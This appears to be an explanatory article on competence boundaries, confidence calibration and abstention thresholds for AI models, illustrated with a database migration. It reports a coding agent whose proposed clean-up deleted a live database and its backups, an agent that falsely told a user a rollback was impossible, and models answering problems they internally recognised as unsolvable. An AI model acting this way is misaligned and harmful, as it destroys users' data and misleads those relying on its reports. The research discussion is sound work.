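# Whether an AI model or its user should decide when a task is outside the model's competence

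## What it means to decide that a task is beyond a model

AI models complete some tasks reliably and fail at others, often with no sign of failure in the output. The model or the user therefore has to judge whether the model can do each task. The model can do this by declining the task or passing it on, and the user can do it by knowing where the model tends to fail.

Suppose a company wants to move its customer database from Oracle, a commercial database system, to PostgreSQL, a free one. The old system also holds a few hundred small programs written in Oracle's own programming language, and someone has to rewrite each one so that it behaves the same way in PostgreSQL. An engineer gives the job to an AI agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. A few hours later, the agent reports that the migration is finished.

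That report may well be wrong. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on this kind of work, using a little over 200 real Oracle programs, and compared the results with Oracle's own output. PostgreSQL's acceptance of a rewritten program proved little, since 9 of 93 accepted programs were wrong before a round of fixes and 25 of 114 were wrong after it. On an early measure of behaviour, a script that did nothing matched Oracle exactly on 11 of 20 programs, while the agent matched it on one. Oracle raised no error on those 11, and the measure counted the absence of an error as a match. Acceptance is also limited evidence in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026). Its migration agent got 91.9% of tasks accepted, but most tasks had reached only static checks, which inspect code without running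 it.

### The competence boundary

A model's competence boundary separates the tasks it completes reliably from those it does not, under stated conditions and with stated tools. The definition includes conditions and tools because changing them can move the boundary. Over about four weeks, Grynets and colleagues raised the number of demonstrably correct programs from 98 of 216 to 167 of 224, and much of the gain came from repairs to the software around the model.

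"Reliably" also needs a definition. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had each model try each question five times. An open-ended maths problem counted as within the model's ability if one attempt was correct; a multiple-choice science question, where guessing is easier, needed three. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) puts a model's frontier wherever its accuracy lies between 30% and 90%, and calls that range an ad hoc rule. Success rates change gradually, so someone has to choose where to set the boundary, and a bank and a hobbyist could reasonably choose differently for the same model. Chance makes the boundary even less exact, since two identical runs of the migration agent differed by about 10 programs in 224.

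The line between what a model can and can't do also doesn't match what people find hard. Researchers call this jagged competence. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), leading models solved well-known puzzles but tended to fail versions made trivially easy, apparently because they had memorised the originals. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 (about 11%), while three people averaged 96.1%. The sets of tasks the models solved only weakly overlapped, so a user who had learned one model's weak spots would know little about another's.

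Part of the reason may be how networks learn the intermediate steps of a task. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studied small networks on an artificial problem whose answers depend on a layer of simpler sums. The networks learned these sums unevenly. Their average error on ordinary inputs was less than a thirtieth of the limit the researchers had set, but they still failed on specially constructed inputs, with misreadings clustered near cut-off values. This accounts for some of the failures in one toy problem, and research has explained little beyond that.

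An average score hides this pattern and can mislead in a second way. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons. In his example, the spans alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which is not. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone willing to trust spans of up to 6 metres would decide to cross based on the engineer's figure. Doubling the number of pylons, which represents a bigger and better model, shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones.

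In the full version, known points fall at random along a line of tasks and the model interpolates between them. For a task at position x between known points a and b, the variance of the error is (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a), which is zero at either end and largest halfway. The gap that a randomly chosen task falls into is on average twice as long as the average gap. This result assumes that the evaluator counts every gap once. A benchmark that sampled tasks in the proportions users bring them would estimate the average correctly, but the engineer needs to know which of the company's programs fall in a gap, and the benchmark would not show that.

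The risk of failure grows with the length of the job. If the agent had a 99% chance of converting each of 224 programs correctly, and its errors were independent, it would have about an 11% chance of converting them all correctly. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord that found models' results on coding tasks fit this pattern, with a roughly constant risk of failure for each additional stretch of work.

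### Inability and refusal

Suppose the agent stops partway through the migration and reports that it cannot continue. It may lack the skill. Perhaps it cannot reliably translate Oracle's queries over tree-shaped records, however much context it has.

A task may also be beyond a model because the model lacks information or tools. The code might refer to a table that the agent has no permission to read, or the agent might have no way to run the old system and compare results. Even skilled work can look flawless when it is based on wrong information. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports an example from the code-review firm CodeRabbit, where an assistant wrote code that looked perfectly valid but relied on false assumptions about the surrounding system. The code would have taken down the live database if the firm had rolled it out.

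The request may also have no correct answer. Nobody can migrate an archive table that never existed, even if the engineer asks for it. *RefusalBench* (2025) lists defects that should make a model decline to answer, including a question about a company's non-existent "Mars division" and a document that gives revenue as both $10 million and $12 million.

These three conditions call for different responses. If the model lacks skill, a stronger model or a human expert can make up for it. If it lacks information, asking the user or getting a new permission can supply it. If the request has no answer, someone needs to point out the flaw, and handing the request to an expert mostly wastes the expert's time. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, counts pointing out the flaw as a form of abstention.

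*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, sorts the grounds for abstaining into the query, the model's knowledge and human values. It puts both missing context and unknowable questions under the query. That grouping makes sense for a chatbot that has only the query to go on. But an agent can often fetch missing context, which is a good reason to separate it from unknowable questions.

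The survey's remaining ground for refusal, human values, has nothing to do with competence. If the engineer asked the agent to copy every customer's details to a private account, the agent could easily do it but might refuse because of the harm or its developer's policy. To the user, this can look the same as a refusal for lack of competence. Wen and colleagues describe an idealised system with separate scores for whether the query is answerable, how confident the model is, and how well the query and answer fit human values. A zero on any score produces a full refusal, and a bare "I can't help with that" does not show which score was zero.

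Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals are only partly separate inside the models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the internal activity behind the two types and found a shared core plus parts specific to each. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the comparison to ambiguous queries and also found partial overlap. Training a model to refuse more often for one reason may therefore make it refuse more often for another, although the first study covered only openly available models and single exchanges.

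### Four jobs inside one decision

Deciding whether the agent should take on the migration involves four jobs:

- estimating the chance that it will succeed;
- setting how much risk is acceptable, usually as a threshold, the lowest estimated chance of success at which the agent goes ahead, which depends on what a failure costs and what a success is worth;
- acting on the two, which means proceeding, abstaining (giving no answer, or stopping work, because failure is likely) or handing the task to a person or another system;
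- bearing the consequences.

A model or user may be good at estimating whether the model will succeed but bad at acting on that estimate, or the reverse. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Before each contract, they asked the model to estimate its chance of completing the task. The models accepted and declined contracts roughly as a rational agent would given those estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the decisions were poor. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found the opposite fault in reasoning models, which answered unsolvable problems despite internal signs that they had recognised them as unsolvable.

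The jobs were also separated in a real migration, which Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, describes in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. In February 2026 he was using the coding agent Claude Code to set up a second site alongside his existing one. The agent advised him to keep the two projects' infrastructure separate, but he overruled it to save money. He was also running it in a mode that skips requests for permission. During a later clean-up, the agent unpacked a file describing the live system into its working folder, then proposed deleting everything the folder described. Grigorev agreed. The command deleted the live database and its backups, and he recovered the data only because Amazon, which hosted it, had kept a hidden copy.

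The agent's judgement was sound at the start of that session and badly wrong at the end. Running the final command took no skill. The agent went wrong because neither it nor Grigorev had taken in that the folder now described the live system. Grigorev had set the level of risk by choosing the mode and giving his approval. He bore the loss from the agent's action and does not blame the agent.

How much damage a mistake does depends on permissions and backups that someone set up beforehand. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) describe this incident and two others in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. In all three, a layer that the agent could not reach saved the data. In one, the agent told its user that a rollback was impossible, but it worked. In their own trials, which used small models and default settings, protected data was permanently lost in none of 432 cases on the database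 Cassandra and in 15% of cases on MySQL. The test setup exaggerates that difference because it purged the log from which MySQL might have rebuilt the data.

At one extreme, the model estimates its own chances of success, judges what risk is acceptable, and proceeds or stops without supervision. At the other, the user must know where the model fails, weigh the stakes, and assign only tasks it can do, while the model attempts whatever it receives. The first arrangement is never quite complete, because if an agent ruins a company's database, the company still bears the loss. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that even when a system runs alone, people set the acceptable level of risk in advance. The three models they tested could use such an instruction. When told that one of two possible answers carried a high risk, the models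 shifted their choices in the appropriate direction.

Most real systems divide these jobs among the model, the user and the surrounding software. Nolan notes that Claude Code has settings that control when the agent must check with the user. In the Oracle migration, the agent might estimate its chance of converting each program correctly, and the engineer might require near-certainty for payroll but much less for an internal report. The software could then hold back any program whose estimate was below the engineer's requirement.

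### Calibration and discrimination

Any such division depends on the estimate, which can have poor calibration, poor discrimination, or both. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that it succeeds at 70% of the tasks to which it assigns 70% confidence. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail.

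Suppose the migration agent reports 80% confidence for every program and converts half of them correctly. It is overconfident by 30 points, and because its confidence is always the same, it doesn't distinguish successes from failures. If its developer trained it to report 50% every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the engineer still wouldn't know which programs to check. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) makes the same point with a model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time.

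The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In plain terms, as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Here are four imaginary agents, each of which converts half the programs correctly:

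| Stated confidence | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for every program | 30 points too high | 0.5 |
| 50% for every program | exact | 0.5 |
| 100% for each success, 99% for each failure | 49.5 points too high | 1.0 |
| 90% for half the programs, of which 90% succeed; 10% for the rest, of which 10% succeed | exact | 0.9 |

The agent in the third row, adapted from an example by Servajean and Servajean, sounds extremely overconfident, but it is the most useful of the four to an engineer who knows how its confidence scores relate to its results. A threshold of 99.5% would sort every program correctly. No threshold works for the agent that always reports 80% confidence, because a threshold of 70% accepts every program and a threshold of 85% rejects them all. With a record of past results, a user can correct for overconfidence but cannot recover a ranking that the confidence scores don't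 contain.

AUROC partly reflects how well the model does the underlying task, as *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) notes, so a higher score need not mean better self-monitoring. Servajean and Servajean prefer a ratio from psychology that divides the information in a model's confidence by the information its answers show it had. A ratio of 1 means the confidence reflects all of that information. GPT-5 and two other models scored between 0.5 and 1 on each of three simple classification tasks.

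A model can also attempt about the right share of problems while misjudging which ones it can solve. One model that Yang and colleagues trained attempted 82.4% of a set of maths problems and delegated the rest to a stronger system. It could solve 81.8% of the full set, so it seemed to know its limits almost perfectly. But only 79% of its individual choices were right, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every problem.

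## How confidence scores and thresholds let a model abstain

Selective prediction is the simplest way to turn a confidence estimate into a decision. The model produces a candidate answer, a scoring step assigns it a confidence score, and software gives the user the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the system abstains. Software that holds back low-scoring programs in the Oracle migration would work this way.

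C. K. Chow developed the method for character recognition in 1957, long before language models existed. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out how the error rate depends on the rejection rate. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, state Chow's rule as a formula in which an input is rejected if the probability of its most probable label is below a threshold T. Suppose a machine gives a smudged digit a 55% chance of being a 3, a 40% chance of being an 8 and a 5% chance of being a 5. With T at 0.5 it reads the digit as a 3, and with T at 0.8 it passes the digit to a clerk. Chow proved that no other rule gives a better trade-off between errors and rejections if the probabilities are exactly right. In practice they are only estimates, which causes many of the method's difficulties.

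### Ways to score confidence

A digit classifier has ten labels to compare, but a language model writes free text, so its developer needs another way to score an answer. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four scoring methods on factual questions.

The confidence score that takes the least extra computation is based on token probabilities, which a language model already calculates as it writes. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the score is the average logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. These probabilities depend on the wording as well as the fact, so when an answer can be phrased in several good ways, each phrasing can look uncertain.

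Another option is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability that the model replies "True" rather than "False". Researchers call this probability P(True).

A third kind of score measures how often the model's answers match when the developer asks it the same question several times. Semantic entropy counts answers as matching if they mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues drew ten extra answers per question, grouped them by meaning and calculated −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Lower entropy means higher confidence. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. A split of seven to three gives 0.61, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30.

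A developer can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. Training it requires answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared the first three scores by setting each threshold so that the system withheld the same number of answers. On average, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong with token probability, 75% with P(True) and 85% with semantic entropy. In a separate comparison, the probe did about as well as semantic entropy.

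The better scores take more resources to produce. Semantic entropy needs ten extra answers to each question, which is practical for trivia but much less so for an agent that works for hours. The probe takes little compute to run but needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a model that makes the same mistake every time looks confident when scored by agreement. If the agent misreads an Oracle function in the same way in all ten attempts, its ten wrong rewrites will agree and receive a high score.

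### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a correct result is worth 1, a wrong one costs L, and abstaining is worth 0. If the chance of success is p, going ahead is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. That is zero or more when

p ≥ L/(1 + L)

so L/(1 + L) is the threshold.

Suppose the agent has a 0.7 chance of completing the database migration. For an engineer who can undo mistakes, a failure might do half as much harm as a success does good, so L = 0.5 and the threshold is 0.33. Letting the agent run is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 on average. For an engineer who can't undo mistakes, L might be 9, so the threshold is 0.9 and letting the agent run is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 on average. Only the first engineer should let it run, even though the task and the chance of success are the same for both.

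Setting the value of abstaining at 0 is a simplification. If a colleague would take over the task, the model's expected performance should be compared with how well that colleague would do.

The model, or a score computed from it, can supply p, but L depends on backups, deadlines and customers, which the user knows about and the model often doesn't. *UtilityBench* (2026) makes the general point that confidence can guide a decision only after someone has specified how bad each outcome would be. Many users would struggle to give an exact figure for L, but they may not need one, because the threshold changes slowly when L is large. Doubling L from 9 to 18 raises the threshold only from 0.90 to 0.95.

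Users can tell a model how serious a mistake would be, but models have done badly at applying a threshold for abstaining based on that information. This is harder than shifting choices in the right direction, which Servajean and Servajean's models did when told that one answer carried a high risk. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering almost every question even when the stated penalty for errors was so high that they should have abstained from most. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call leading models "penalty-blind" for the same reason.

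Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether twelve versions of small open models followed a threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly reduced abstentions, when it should have increased them. The models were reacting to the option to abstain and hardly at all to how heavily the threshold penalized errors. Even when Moon also told the models the probability that their candidate answer was correct, such as 80%, they scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

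Larger models do somewhat better. Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had never answered. For now, it seems safer for the user to choose the threshold and for ordinary software to apply it.

A user can also lower L by checking the work. Suppose the engineer who can't undo mistakes tests the new system beside the old one before switching over, and catches 90% of failures. The loss is 0.5 for a failure that is caught and still 9 for one that is missed. The average loss per failure falls to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.35, and the threshold falls from 0.9 to 1.35/2.35, or about 0.57, so an agent with a 0.7 chance of success is now worth running.

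The check must have a low cost, because the engineer bears that cost whether or not the migration has worked. A check that costs 0.1 raises the threshold to (1.35 + 0.1)/2.35, or 0.62, and one that costs 0.4 raises it to 0.74, which rules the agent out again. The check must also detect failures reliably. If it catches only half of them, the threshold is 0.83 even when the check costs nothing. A script that counts the absence of an error message as a match, like the early measure in Grynets and colleagues' migration trial, could easily miss half of the failures.

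### Coverage and selective risk

A higher threshold usually prevents errors but leaves more cases unanswered. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) formalised this trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* using coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers.

Suppose the agent rewrites ten programs, with confidence scores of 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.86, 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25. The programs scored 0.80, 0.55 and 0.25 are wrong. In the last two columns below, each program the system releases adds 1 if it is correct and subtracts L if it is wrong.

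| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong programs released | Selective risk | Total value, L = 0.5 | Total value, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 0 | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 3.5 | −5 |
| 0.60 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 5.5 | −3 |
| 0.33 | 90% | 2 | 22% | 6 | −11 |
| None | 100% | 3 | 30% | 5.5 | −20 |

Of these thresholds, 0.33 is best for the user with L = 0.5 and 0.90 is best for the user with L = 9, as the formula predicts. For the user with L = 9, releasing the top five programs is worse than releasing none. Selective risk is lower at 70% coverage than at 50% because the wrong program with a score of 0.80 ranks above two correct ones. A perfect ranking would put all three wrong programs at the bottom.

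Coverage and selective risk have to be read together. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model gives far more right answers (72% of all questions against about 5%) but also more wrong ones (8% against 0.05%). A fair comparison of how well the models choose when to abstain has to hold coverage fixed, because the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

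A user who can't put a figure on L can set a target for one of these quantities instead. They can cap the selective risk and have the model answer as many cases as the cap allows, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls the bounded-improvement model. They can also fix the coverage and minimise errors, which suits a team whose experts have time for only a limited number of rejected cases.

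Abstaining lowers risk only if the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested six language models on two sets of scientific questions, scoring confidence by how clearly the evidence supported or contradicted each claim. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, withholding the least confident fifth of answers cut the error rate from about 60% to about 50%. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the same step raised the error rate slightly for all six models. GPT-4o mini's, for example, rose from 51.5% to 56%. The paper reports large reductions in error on both sets when the system abstained much more often, but a user who wanted most of the biomedical questions answered would have gained nothing from this score.

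### Guaranteed error rates

El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that a classifier can avoid all mistakes by abstaining, if the correct rule is one of a finite number of candidates. The classifier keeps every candidate that fits its training examples and abstains whenever those candidates give different answers. As the number of examples grows, it abstains on a smaller share of cases. With infinitely many candidates, it is generally not guaranteed to answer any cases. Practical methods therefore aim for a low error rate rather than zero errors.

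Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, show how to set the threshold that an answer's confidence score must pass. The user picks a maximum error rate, such as 10%. The developer runs the model on a calibration set of tasks with known answers and records each answer's score and whether it was correct. For every candidate threshold, the developer can then count the answers that would pass and calculate their error rate. That rate might be low by luck, so the method adds a safety margin. It then chooses the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the error rate plus the margin within the user's maximum.

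The simpler of the two margins is √(ln(1/γ)/2n), where n is the number of answers that pass the threshold and γ is the chance the user will accept that the true error rate exceeds the calculated limit. Suppose 500 answers pass and 25 of them, or 5%, are wrong. With γ at 0.05, the margin is 5.5 points, so the true error rate is probably no more than 10.5%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact calculation, lowers that limit to about 7%. If only 100 answers pass and 5 are wrong, the simpler method gives a limit of 17%, so strict guarantees need many labelled tasks.

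In Dong and Shinnou's tests, Llama 3.1 8B got 27% of a set of common-sense questions wrong when it answered all of them. With the error rate capped at 10%, it answered 61% of the questions and got 9% of those wrong. With a 5% cap, it answered 39% and got 4% wrong. For the weaker Vicuna 7B, which got 41% wrong when it answered everything, no threshold met the 5% cap in any of 100 random splits of the data. The method then reports that the target is unattainable, so a user can find this out before a migration.

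The guarantee covers all the accepted answers taken together, so if 1,000 programs are accepted and 40 of them fail, the error rate is 4% even if all 40 failures are among the company's 50 payroll programs. The proof assumes a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with the allowed chance of error divided among them. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score as a threshold without dividing that chance, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their results. Average error rates still stayed under the cap in nearly every setting.

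The most serious limitation is the assumption of exchangeability, that new tasks resemble another random draw from the calibration set. If the agent's calibration set contained only routine reports, a score of 0.9 might correspond to 95% success on reports but 60% on payroll. If a third of the programs that pass were now payroll programs, the overall error rate would be about 17% instead of 5%, and no one could tell from the scores.

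The guarantee can therefore catch tasks beyond the model's competence if they resemble the model's past failures. It is unreliable for new kinds of tasks, which is often when the user most needs to know whether the model can do them.

Even a modest change in the questions can undo the benefit of a trained selector or a calibrated threshold. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to judge Qwen3-14B's answers, using 8,000 answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. On new TriviaQA questions, the selector had 30.9% coverage and a 14.5% error rate, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for the model's own calibrated P(True) score. When they applied the same selector to NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions, it still did better than the model's own score, but under the paper's scoring rule the system would have scored higher by answering nothing. Similarly, Moon found that a threshold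 calibrated on the test questions themselves clearly beat asking the model to abstain with a stated threshold of 0.5, but a threshold calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on another set, PopQA, did worse than asking with a stated threshold of 0.75.

If someone notices that the tasks have changed, a developer can label a sample of the new ones and calibrate again. The developer can also set a separate threshold for each kind of task. Fumera and colleagues showed that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, a single threshold may not give the best trade-off between accuracy and rejections, while separate thresholds for each class can do at least as well and sometimes better. In their test on remote-sensing images of farmland with five types of land cover, separate thresholds improved accuracy for the same number of rejections. But they chose the thresholds using the test data, which inflates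 the result. In the migration, separate thresholds for payroll and reports would help only after the engineer had enough marked examples of each.

### Building abstention into the model

A developer can also train a model to choose between answering and abstaining, usually with reinforcement learning, rather than filter its answers. Some of these models make fewer errors than a filtered version of the model they started from, but Zhang and colleagues found that the gain came mainly from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

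One study examined TruthRL, a training method that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared each trained model with the original model, using a semantic-entropy threshold to make the original answer the same share of questions. When both models answer the same share, the trained model can have a lower error rate only because it answers more questions correctly or because it is better at withholding answers that would have been wrong.

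For example, when both systems answered 72.7% of TriviaQA questions, the filtered version of Qwen2.5-7B got 22.1% of its answers wrong and the trained version got 16.2% wrong, a difference of 5.9 points. Better answering lowered the error rate by 6.1 points, but the trained version was slightly worse at choosing which answers to withhold, which raised the rate by 0.2 points.

The pattern held across three models and three sets of questions. Better answering reduced the error rate by an average of 5.07 percentage points. The original models would have wrongly answered 84.29% of the questions on which the trained models abstained, and 84.64% of those on which a plain threshold on semantic entropy led to abstention. The trained models therefore chose when to abstain about as well as that threshold did. Comparing them only with a threshold on token probability would have hidden this, because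 they chose much better than that weaker score did.

If the benefit comes from better answers, a developer could train the model only to answer correctly and use a confidence threshold to decide when it abstains. Zhang and colleagues tried this, using a probe's output as the confidence score. At equal coverage, this approach had an error rate on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, but the advantage was small and came mostly from one of the three models. The advantage over two other methods of abstention training was larger, at 8.1 and 9.4 points. Training for accuracy sometimes made the model's own confidence signals less informative, particularly in Llama 3.1 8B, so the developer should refit the probe after training.

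The larger practical difference is who controls the threshold. TruthRL's standard rewards penalise a wrong answer as much as they reward a correct one, so L is 1 and the model should answer when p is at least 0.5. Changing the reward for abstaining to −0.5 or 0.5 should move that threshold to 0.25 or 0.75. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage differed by less than 5 percentage points between the versions trained with the three abstention rewards. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B answered 79%, 78% and 77% of questions. Mohamadi and colleagues had more success on logic puzzles, maths and medical questions, where training with different penalties produced models with different levels of caution. But each level of caution needed its own model, and a single model that took the penalty as an instruction did less well.

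With an external threshold, the engineer with a backup and the one without can use the same model at different settings. A model that has learned to abstain gives both the same level of caution, set by its training. Software can make it more cautious but can't recover answers the model withheld. Zhang and colleagues tested only short factual questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, leaving larger models and agents to future work.

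## How well language models predict their own success

Token probabilities and semantic entropy are used to assess an answer that the model has already written. An engineer deciding whether to let a model migrate a database needs an estimate before the model starts, because a failed attempt can waste hours and damage the database. Researchers call this earlier estimate in-advance confidence, and the simplest way to get it is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed.

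In tests from 2025 and early 2026, language models nearly always overestimated their chances of success, and their estimates only weakly distinguished the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so these results are out of date for the best systems.

### Estimates before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues gave models 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public test. They told each model not to solve the task yet, but to estimate the percentage chance that it would solve it in one attempt. They also warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The models attempted the same tasks separately, so the researchers could compare the estimates with the true success rate.

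Every model tested overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks by likelihood of success. Among Anthropic's Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and ranking tended to improve. Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models showed no such trend, but several of them still ranked tasks better than most Claude models did.

The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, the private working that many recent models do before they reply. Otherwise, a model could have solved the task in private and reported its confidence in that solution instead of predicting whether it would succeed. The drawback is that most people would let a model think before asking it for such a prediction. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since replaced.

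People may be no better than models at predicting their own success. Barkan and colleagues did not compare models with people, but they cite work by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's did, or better.

### Contracts that cost money to fail

In the contract test, each model received nine offers in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. The model could see every earlier contract, including its own decisions, code and results. To control the odds of success, the researchers collected 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, then built one sequence for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

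Half the contracts were therefore worth accepting. A model that accepted every contract or none would earn nothing on average, and a perfect predictor would earn 50 cents per contract. The set left out every task that some models solved and others failed, so these tasks were probably easier to tell apart than ordinary ones.

If a model accepts a share a of the solvable contracts and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is (a − b)/2 dollars. A model that accepts 99% of the solvable contracts and 95% of the unsolvable ones earns 2 cents per contract. If it raises its threshold until it accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents. It can do this without ranking the contracts any better.

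The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 increased their profits the most as they went along, mainly because they declined more contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut the share it accepted to about half. Its profit rose, but its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50% throughout, even though the models were instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

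Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' choices fitted the models' own estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for the cut-off that best separated the estimates on accepted contracts from those on declined ones. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all of the decisions.

The researchers also worked out what the choices implied about the value of money to each model. At its cut-off p, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

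p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

where w is the profit so far and u(w) is the value of having it. With u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a cut-off of 0.75 gives u(−1) = −3. An agent with that cut-off treats losing a dollar as three times as bad as winning one is good.

By this measure, every model was more cautious than the equal stakes required. That caution partly offset the overconfidence, because a model that overstates its chances does better with a high cut-off. An engineer can't rely on the two errors offsetting each other in the same way if the stakes change.

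This is also a fairly weak test of rationality. The researchers fitted the cut-offs after seeing the choices, and a cut-off fits easily when a model accepts almost everything. For any cut-off between 0 and 1, the equation gives values that rise with profit, so checking that they rise adds no evidence.

Better self-prediction would bring risks as well as benefits. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can expose the attacker, so an agent that could predict which steps would fail would be more useful to a criminal.

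### Estimates during and after the work

An agent learns more about a task as it works, so its estimates of whether it will succeed should improve. To test this, Barkan and colleagues had ten versions of OpenAI and Claude models try to fix 499 real bugs in open-source software, taken from a collection called SWE-bench Verified. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After every call, it estimated its chance of fixing the bug.

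Most models' estimates did not improve as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so. Four of the ten versions, all from OpenAI, ranked the jobs significantly better after submitting their work than after the first call. The Sonnet models' ranking improved early on, when their confidence rose fastest on the jobs they would complete. Then their confidence gradually rose on the jobs they would fail too, until the ranking was worse than at the start. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

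Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where an average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. The same model did the work and estimated the chance of success, but in separate sessions. The estimating sessions could read the code but not run it. One made its estimate before the work began, another after reviewing the finished fix, and a third after reviewing the fix with instructions to look for bugs.

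The table shows the average estimate at each point, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Jobs completed | Before the work | Review of the finished fix | Review that looks for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models have since been superseded. They mostly erred by overestimating their chances of success. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates on failed jobs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates on successful jobs were below 30%.

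The weak ranking also limits how much a user can gain by choosing jobs with high estimates. Suppose the estimates for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, and 35% of jobs succeed. Running only the half with the highest estimates would raise the success rate to about 43% with an AUROC of 0.62, or about 63% with an AUROC of 0.9.

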